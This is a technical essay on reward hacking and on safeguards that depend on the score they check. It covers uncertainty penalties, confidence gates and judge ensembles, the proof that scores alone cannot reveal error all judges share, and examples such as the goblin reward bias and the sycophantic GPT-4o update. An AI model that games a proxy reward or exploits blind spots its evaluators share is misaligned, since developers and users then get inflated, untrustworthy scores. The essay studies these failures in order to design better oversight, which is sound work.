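# Safeguards that depend on the signal they check: uncertainty penalties, confidence gates and self-triggered escalation

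## How a safeguard comes to depend on the score it checks

AI developers often train a model against a learned score and then add a safeguard in case the score is wrong. One common safeguard lowers a response's score when the scoring model is uncertain about it. Another limits the harm in a model's responses, as estimated by a second learned model. A third lets an AI agent act alone unless its own confidence is low. How well these safeguards work depends on a learned signal, often the same one they are meant to check. "Circular safeguard" is shorthand for these designs, not an established term. They come from separate literatures on reward modelling, constrained training and human oversight, which seldom group them together.

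OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the kind of scoring error that calls for a safeguard. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality and later found that the reward signal for it favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the mentions also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

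OpenAI describes no confidence check on this signal, so the following example is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. A learned scoring model has the same fault, and its designers halve the score of any answer unless the model gives at least a 90% probability that a person would prefer it to a plain alternative. Two answers to a physics question are equally good, but one mentions a goblin and the model scores it three points higher. Under the standard formula for turning score differences into probabilities, three points mean 95%, so the goblin answer keeps its full score. The 95% is calculated from the mistaken three-point difference, so it adds no new information. The gate would do some good where the model scores two answers nearly equally, because it would shrink a doubtful reward, but it would not catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

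### The proxy and its optimum

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call that distribution the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

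$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gave the 95% above. The score $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward, which stands in for true quality, $r^*(x,y)$. Experiments can only approximate true quality, using a stronger reward model, a program that checks answers, or human judgement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between proxy reward and true quality the proxy gap. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of improving true quality. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where true quality starts to fall.

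There are two standard ways to push. Best-of-n leaves the policy alone: it samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's probabilities, usually with a charge for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The charge uses the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses and equals zero when the two policies agree. With $\beta$ as the price per unit of divergence, training maximises

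$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve the second line for $r$ and put the result into the first. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

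So each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by a single point, the error multiplies that response's odds relative to the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a similar dependence for the true reward that a policy loses by following a proxy, with the proxy's influence growing exponentially as the penalty loosens.

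If two responses have the same score, the exponential factors cancel and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, used this property as a baseline for training against a program that accepts or rejects answers. At the optimum, accepted wrong answers should keep exactly their original share of the accepted probability. Training departed from this baseline when a tiny transformer learned single-digit multiplication on 64 prompts, with a program that also accepted one wrong answer per prompt. Wrong answers made up about 0.128 of the accepted probability before training. Their share fell to 0.025 when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, and ended at 0.160, with a wide spread between runs, when all prompts accepted the same one. Prompts share the model's parameters, so an update on one prompt also changes the model's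 answers to others. The closed-form optimum is useful for working out how a safeguard changes the target of training, but less reliable for predicting the result of a particular run.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

Human labels are too expensive for tracking true quality throughout an optimisation run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded how the gold score changed.

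It rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, which would clash with the KL coefficient above.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = a/2b$, with a gain of $a^2/4b$, and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Under best-of-n, halving $b$ with $a$ fixed therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy model grew. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

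Gao and colleagues also tested whether the best-of-n curve could predict results beyond the data used to choose its form. They chose the form from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the test extended the range from about 6 to about 10 nats (units of divergence based on the natural logarithm).

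Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy equals a normally distributed gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, but with a slope below one. Selecting responses with high proxy scores therefore leads to overestimates of their gold scores, but not to worse responses on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding. A safeguard against overoptimisation has to react to those responses in particular, and measuring label noise will not identify them.

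In the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that KL penalties, reward clipping and early stopping cap the available gain without separating earned reward from hacked reward. A fixed KL penalty is not circular, since it measures distance from the starting policy and does not depend on the proxy. However, it penalizes useful and harmful departures of the same size equally.

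The same rise and fall has since appeared in setups very different from the original. Direct preference optimisation and related methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell in three such methods. Runs with loose KL budgets peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured best-of-n on school mathematics problems, using known answers instead of a gold model. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from graded lists of criteria, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%.

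A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to where the gold score peaks. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, yet the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher gold peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Loosening the KL constraint raised the gold score within the range the study tried, so the turning point can be far from the starting policy. But the gold judge, the proxies and the policies all came from one model family, Qwen3. When a different Qwen3 judge compared samples of the outputs, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which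 is close to chance. An experiment on overoptimisation needs a measure of quality that does not share the proxy's faults, and a gold model only partly meets that need. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one: with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

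$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The formula comes from two limits on how much true reward a policy can gain. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$ can gain no more than $s\sqrt{2K}$, however much it has learned. The data set the second limit. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so they can at best identify the top one among those, and the top of $2M$ random draws lies only about $s\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean. The two limits are roughly equal when $K$ is near $\log M$, so that is the recommended KL budget. Ignoring constants, a developer who goes from 600 comparisons to 300,000 can raise the budget from about 6.4 to 12.6 nats, which raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

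The square-root-log curve fitted the peak gold reward well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies but less well for the larger ones. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on full policy training.

Past $K = \log M$ the formula is flat, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, because the proxies differ. The proof constructs an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy's average score equals the average true reward under every policy that uses the same data, so extra optimisation is wasted but harmless. A trained reward model has no such guarantee on unfamiliar responses. Whether extra optimisation does damage therefore depends on whether the score already discounts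 for what the data leave unknown. Uncertainty penalties and confidence gates are attempts to add that discount afterwards.

### Signal, reading and response

The ideal safeguard would act in proportion to the proxy gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims for nearly this, weakening learning updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. But measuring the gap requires measuring true quality, and anyone who could do that for every response would train on true quality and drop the proxy. The designer therefore has to choose a stand-in, and the easiest to obtain are quantities that the training system already computes, such as the reward model's confidence. Using one of these is usually how a safeguard comes to depend on the score it checks.

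Any safeguard of this kind has three parts. The signal checked is the learned quantity that may be wrong. The reading, written $u(x,y)$, is the quantity that determines how strongly the safeguard acts. The response is what the safeguard then does, and it takes one of four forms.

- A penalty subtracts a multiple of the reading from the score, giving $r - \lambda u$.
- A gate multiplies the score by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the reading, as in the goblin example.
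- A constraint keeps an estimated quantity under a limit and relaxes when the estimate is comfortably low. Safe RLHF, a method with a separate cost model for harm, works this way.
- Escalation passes the decision to a stronger model or a person when the reading crosses a threshold.

The penalty of Yu and colleagues shows the parts in a working system. The signal it checks is a reward model's score in best-of-n selection. The reading, $u$, is the squared prediction error of a small second network, trained on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features. This error tends to be larger on unusual responses. The safeguard responds by subtracting $\lambda u$ from the score before the winner is chosen.

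### Degrees of dependence

Two safeguards with the same response can differ greatly in how much their readings depend on the signal. The table is ordered from most dependent to least.

| Degree | Source of the reading | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | The score itself, in another form | A gate on the confidence implied by a score difference |
| Same model | Other outputs or internal features of the scoring model | The feature-prediction penalty of Yu and colleagues |
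| Shared data or ancestry | A different model with common labels, base model or family | A penalty on disagreement among reward models; a constraint on a learned cost |
| Same agent | The agent whose behaviour the safeguard limits | Reward weighted by the policy's own certainty; deference while an agent is unsure of its goal; escalation on low self-reported confidence |
| Independent source | Evidence whose errors have separate causes | A person's spot check; a measurement of the real outcome |

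The position of "same agent" is the least settled. An agent's confidence may have little to do with the reward model's errors, which would be a reason to place it near the bottom. But training changes the agent and, with it, the agent's confidence readings, while a frozen reward model stays the same.

Judges can be closely or distantly related, and their errors are correlated in both cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open-weight judges provides as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation, but by less than the number of judges would suggest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that search can exploit the part of the error that an ensemble's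 members share.

A safeguard can also depend on the score it checks because both draw on the same data, even with no second model involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, in a type of test whose metrics include the same ratings. OpenAI does not draw the connection, but a preference for agreeable answers would raise both the reward and the test result. Separately from the ratings, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the positive user signals and began rolling it back within days.

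## Why evaluators' scores cannot reveal an error they all share

A developer who distrusts one reward model can average the scores of several and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works when the models make different mistakes, but if they all overrate the same responses, the average keeps the error and the developer gets no warning. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab separate these two kinds of error and prove that the scores alone cannot show how large the shared error is.

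### Shared and private error

Suppose $J$ judges score response $y$ to prompt $x$ on a common scale. The judges may be reward models or language models prompted to give grades. Afrin and Shihab write each score as a sum:

$$s_j(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is true quality. The offset $b_j(x)$ is the amount judge $j$ adds to the score of every response to prompt $x$, so it cannot change which response wins. The error $e_j$ varies from response to response and can change the winner. It averages to zero over the candidate responses to each prompt, because any nonzero average is counted in the offset.

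In the simplest case, judge $j$'s error has two parts, $e_j = c + p_j$. The shared part $c$ is the same for every judge, while the private part $p_j$ varies independently between judges. (Afrin and Shihab write $u_j$ for the private part, but $u$ already denotes the reading above.) For example, a bias toward long answers that all the judges picked up from similar training data is part of $c$, and a quirk from one judge's training run is part of $p_j$.

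Averaging $J$ independent private errors divides their variance by $J$. It does nothing to the shared error, which is identical in every score. The error of the panel's average, $\bar e$, therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{J}$$

Disagreement, $D$, is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean score. Subtracting the panel mean from a judge's score cancels both the true quality and the shared error, since every judge's score contains them. If the judges also have the same offset, only private error remains:

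$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

The two quantities add up to $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(p_j)$, the error variance of a single judge. So if two panels have equally noisy judges, the panel that disagrees less has the larger error in its average. The table shows this for two invented panels of four judges, where each judge has an error variance of 1.

| | Correlated panel | Independent panel |
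|---|---|---|
| Shared variance, $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Private variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$ | 0.4 | 1 |
| Variance of the average's error | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Effective number of judges | 1.43 | 4 |

Members of the correlated panel disagree less than half as much as members of the other panel, but their average score has 2.8 times the error variance. A safeguard that discounts scores in proportion to disagreement would discount the riskier panel's scores less.

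The effective number in the last row is the number of fully independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, it equals

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

In the correlated panel, $\rho$ is 0.6. As $J$ grows, the effective number of judges approaches $1/\rho$, so a thousand such judges would count for fewer than 1.67 independent ones.

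Disagreement still gives a lower bound on the variance of the average's error. Under these assumptions, combining the two variance formulas gives $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathbb{E}[D]/(J-1)$, so the variance is at least $\mathbb{E}[D]/(J-1)$. For the independent panel, this bound is 0.25, which equals the true variance. For the correlated panel, it is 0.10, while the true variance is 0.70, because the bound leaves out the shared variance of 0.6.

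### The identification limit

Perhaps a cleverer statistic than disagreement could recover the shared error, for example by looking for patterns across thousands of prompts. Afrin and Shihab rule this out with a short argument. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add it to true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$s_j = (r^* + h) + b_j + (e_j - h)$$

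The two changes cancel, so every score and any statistic computed from the scores stay the same, even though true quality and the shared error have both changed. Adding judges or responses doesn't help, because the changes cancel in every score. Distinguishing the possibilities requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption that rules out some choices of $h$.

In the goblin example from the previous section, suppose four judges all score the physics answer with a goblin three points above the one without. The answers may be equally good and all four judges may share the same three-point error, or the goblin may really improve the answer by three points. The scores are identical in both cases. A person can tell which is true by reading the two answers, but that is evidence from outside the panel.

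A hypothetical change to $r^*$ also leaves a judge's internal features and stated confidence unchanged, so they cannot identify the shared error by themselves either. The penalty that Yu and colleagues place on unusual features also assumes that judges overrate unusual responses more than ordinary ones. That may well be true, but confirming it requires evidence beyond the features.

Earlier work on combining classifiers ran into a simpler form of the problem. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that the model's rules fit the data equally well if you reverse every true answer and replace each classifier's error rate with one minus that rate. Judges that are right 90% of the time then look the same as judges that are right 10% of the time. Assuming that judges beat chance removes this ambiguity, but not the one in Afrin and Shihab's proof, because $h$ can change the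 quality of a single kind of response, such as responses with goblins, and leave the judges right about nearly everything else.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a parallel result for AI agents that screen items before a human expert sees them. They assume that the agents' outputs reflect an item's relevance only through a shared representation. Under this assumption, the pattern of outputs is the same whether the agents' consensus is right or wrong. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The nominations alone would be equally consistent with the experts accepting all 200 or none. Chang and Zhang connect the result to older work on calibrating sensors, where comparing instruments reveals their biases relative to one another but not a bias they all share.

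### How far search can inflate the score

Shared error matters more when something is searching for high scores. Best-of-n sampling on the panel's average tends to pick a winner with a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect on the assumption that the average's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Leaving aside the judges' average offset, the winner's score then exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

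$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

The proof bounds the largest error among the $n$ candidates, since the winner's error cannot be larger than that. Call the candidates' errors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and pick any $t>0$. The exponential of $t$ times the largest error is no more than the sum of the exponentials of all $n$, and each of those has an expected value of at most $e^{t^2v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

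$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals the bound.

With 32 candidates, the bound is about 2.20 for the correlated panel in the table and 1.32 for the independent one, in units of a single judge's standard deviation. Because the bound grows only with the square root of $\log n$, the independent panel would need 16,384 candidates for its bound to reach 2.20. A similar argument limits how much quality the search loses. The winner scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so it can be worse by no more than the difference between the two candidates' errors. The expected loss is therefore at most twice the bound, or 4.41 for the correlated panel and 2.63 for the independent one.

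Typical results are well below these bounds. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors in 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates. The average largest error never exceeded 79% of its bound. The overstatement in the winner's score never exceeded 56%, since a response can also win by being good. The loss of quality stayed below 12% of its bound.

The bound also doesn't cover all reward hacking. It applies only to candidates from a fixed distribution, or to an adaptive search in which the errors stay centred on zero with the same limited spread at every step. Training a policy can break that condition by moving it towards responses that the judges overrate. The fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured is probably an example, since they attribute it to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For such responses, a variance estimated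 on ordinary outputs can be far too low.

### How correlated real evaluators are

Measuring shared error requires independent evidence of quality, and studies have used different kinds. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models with another reward model from a different family. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked language models whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations fits a story, and took the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three question sets with a larger panel. The figures below from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* come from 400 pairs of responses in which the better response is known.

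| Source | Judges | Number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab | Reward models from three families | 4 | 1.49–1.56 |
| Kohli | Language models from seven families | 9 | 2.18–2.48 |
| Li, Yu and Li | Language models | 32 | 1.97–2.23 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.77 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 |

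The figure of about 1.5 for four reward models is probably too low, because any noise in the reference model enters every judge's measured error in the same way and is indistinguishable from shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two independent references. Adding judges did help in their tests. With 32 candidates, going from one judge to four cut the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

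On Kohli's main set of 1,000 questions, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number of independent judges, from 2.18 to 1.94.

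Some of this correlation could come from the questions, since even people who judge independently tend to misjudge the same ambiguous items. Kohli's human labels allow a rough check. Ten labels drawn independently from each question's human answers have an effective number of 5.79, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08. The nine models' average was 0.39, so such ambiguity seems to account for only a small part of the models' correlation.

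Broader surveys also find that models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that shared errors limited a majority vote of 15 models, which scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

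Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. This is a concern for training because a policy trained from the same kind of model as its judge may start with errors that the judge tends to accept.

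There is only weak evidence that choosing judges from different developers, a common remedy, helps. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two models are wrong together also depends on their individual error rates, and a model from a different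 family may be less accurate.

The effective number is also a poor guide to rare cases in which every judge fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all gave wrong answers to 3.3% of the questions in one test. A standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation, 0.46, predicted 0.11%. The estimate comes from only 16 questions, but shared failures matter because a search for high scores would favour responses that fool every judge. All these studies except Afrin and Shihab's measure verdicts on fixed questions or response pairs. Judges' errors could be more or less correlated on responses that a policy has learned to produce.

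### What the limit leaves open

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores cannot reveal the size of a shared error, but their proof doesn't show that the error is large. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average error correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five open-weight ones gave an effective number of 3.83, compared with 1.88 for the frontier judges alone.

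Highly correlated judges can also have a small total error. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, while the five open-weight judges averaged 66%. Dividing the variance of a typical judge's error by the effective number gives roughly 0.05 for the three frontier judges and 0.08 for the five open-weight ones, so the frontier panel's average is more accurate even though its judges are less independent. Its majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. A developer choosing a panel therefore needs to know both how accurate the judges are and how correlated they are, and measuring either requires trusted labels.

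Assumptions about the structure of the problem can recover part of the missing information without labels. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true. This is consistent with the identification limit, because logic rules out the possibility that both claims are true, and with it some choices of $h$.

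The two claims could swap truth values without contradiction, so the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true claim in 6 of those, so the check certifies 6 shared errors and misses 4. In their experiments with 15 open-weight models, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after they corrected for a tendency to say yes. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently would rarely contradict itself, so the check would catch almost no errors, however many remained.

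Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, make a stronger assumption to estimate quality itself. They treat judges' scores as the product of a few hidden factors: quality and confounders such as verbosity. If few judges are linked except through these factors, and the factors meet some further conditions, the correlations between scores are enough to separate them. The correlations don't identify which factor is quality. For continuous scores, CARE by default chooses the factor behind the strongest shared variation, so if every judge responded more strongly to length than to quality, it would choose length. Where that is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores, although it did no better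 than a plain average in Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems.

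## When an uncertainty penalty or confidence gate makes reward hacking worse

A safeguard that relies on evaluators' scores will miss errors that all the evaluators share. It can also be worse than having no safeguard. A policy's probabilities add up to one, so when a penalty makes one response less likely, it makes others more likely, and these may include errors that the penalty missed.

### The covariance condition

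For a single prompt, write $q(y)$ for the true quality of response $y$ (earlier $r^*$), and keep $r(y)$ for its score and $u(y)$ for the reading. The best policy for the penalised score $r - \lambda u$ is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y)-\lambda u(y))/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $\beta$ is the price of moving away from it, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose for now that training changes only the policy, and that $q$, $r$ and $u$ stay fixed for each response.

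To find the effect of a slightly stronger penalty, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $\lambda$. The penalty term contributes $-u(y)/\beta$, and $\log Z$ changes at the rate $-\mathbb{E}[u]/\beta$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\lambda(y)}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{u(y) - \mathbb{E}[u]}{\beta}$$

Responses with above-average readings lose probability and the others gain it. Multiplying by $\pi_\lambda(y)\,q(y)$ and summing over responses gives the effect on expected true quality:

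$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,u)$$

The covariance is the average of $(q-\mathbb{E}[q])(u-\mathbb{E}[u])$ over the current policy's responses. A slightly stronger penalty helps only if this covariance is negative, which means that worse responses tend to have higher uncertainty readings.

This is a standard identity, applied here to penalties. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to explain why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They also give an exact version for any amount of optimisation. For a penalty, with $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_0$ taken under the unpenalised policy, it becomes

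$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q] - \mathbb{E}_0[q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(q,\, e^{-\lambda u/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{-\lambda u/\beta}\big]}$$

If the reading is a yes-or-no flag and the policy produces flagged responses with probability $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average quality between flagged and unflagged responses. The penalty helps only if flagged responses are worse on average, and it has little effect if almost all or almost no responses are flagged.

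Replacing $q$ with $u$ in the identity shows that the policy's average uncertainty changes at the rate $-\mathrm{Var}(u)/\beta$, which is never positive. A stronger penalty therefore lowers average uncertainty whether or not quality improves, so a fall in uncertainty during training doesn't show that the penalty is working.

### A penalty that lowers true quality

The following example has three responses with invented numbers. The starting policy gives them equal probability, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

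| Response | True quality | Score | Reading | Probability without penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The reward model overrates both B and C, but only B looks uncertain. The penalty cuts B's probability by 0.31. Of that, 0.26 goes to C and only 0.05 to A, so expected true quality falls from about −0.27 to −0.48, even as the average uncertainty reading drops from 0.50 to 0.22. A stronger penalty would lower true quality further, because C has the lowest uncertainty reading and would eventually take all the probability.

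If C also had a reading of 1, the same penalty would raise expected quality to about +0.22. The break-even reading for C is about 0.37 at $\lambda = 2$, but about 0.49 for a very weak penalty. If C's reading is between those values, a weak penalty hurts and a penalty of 2 helps. The covariance gives the effect of a small change in $\lambda$. The effect of a large penalty is the sum of many small changes, with the covariance recalculated at each step.

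A principled choice of $\lambda$ doesn't remove the problem. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ for a reward model that outputs a normal distribution over rewards, with the distribution's variance as the reading. They imagine an adversary who can shift that distribution towards lower rewards but is penalised for the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. In the example, $\lambda$ would be 0.5, and expected quality would still fall, to −0.33. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

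The older theory of pessimism in reinforcement learning sets a different requirement for the penalty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a penalty large enough that the penalised score never exceeds a response's true quality. Yu and colleagues have the same aim for their best-of-n penalty, and add that the penalised score should be close to true quality for good responses. Together, these properties guarantee that the winner is nearly as good as the best candidate. The winner's quality is at least its penalised score, which is at least the best candidate's penalised score, and that is only slightly below the best candidate's quality.

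Response C violates the first property badly, because its penalised score is 1.8 and its true quality is −1. With a reading of 1, its penalised score is 0, which is still too high, but the penalty raised average quality in that case. A penalty can therefore help on average without giving any guarantee. The guarantee is also hard to obtain in practice, because the size of the penalty is usually based on the statistical error of estimating rewards from limited data. If the people who label the data all overrate long answers, more labels of the same kind will shrink the penalty without reducing the bias.

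### Predicting real training runs

A recent robotics study suggests that the identity is a good guide to the direction of change, even though real training runs can depart from the closed-form optimum. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against learned models that score camera images. One task was to open the middle drawer, and a common error was to open a different one. Before training, the reward model Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts together.

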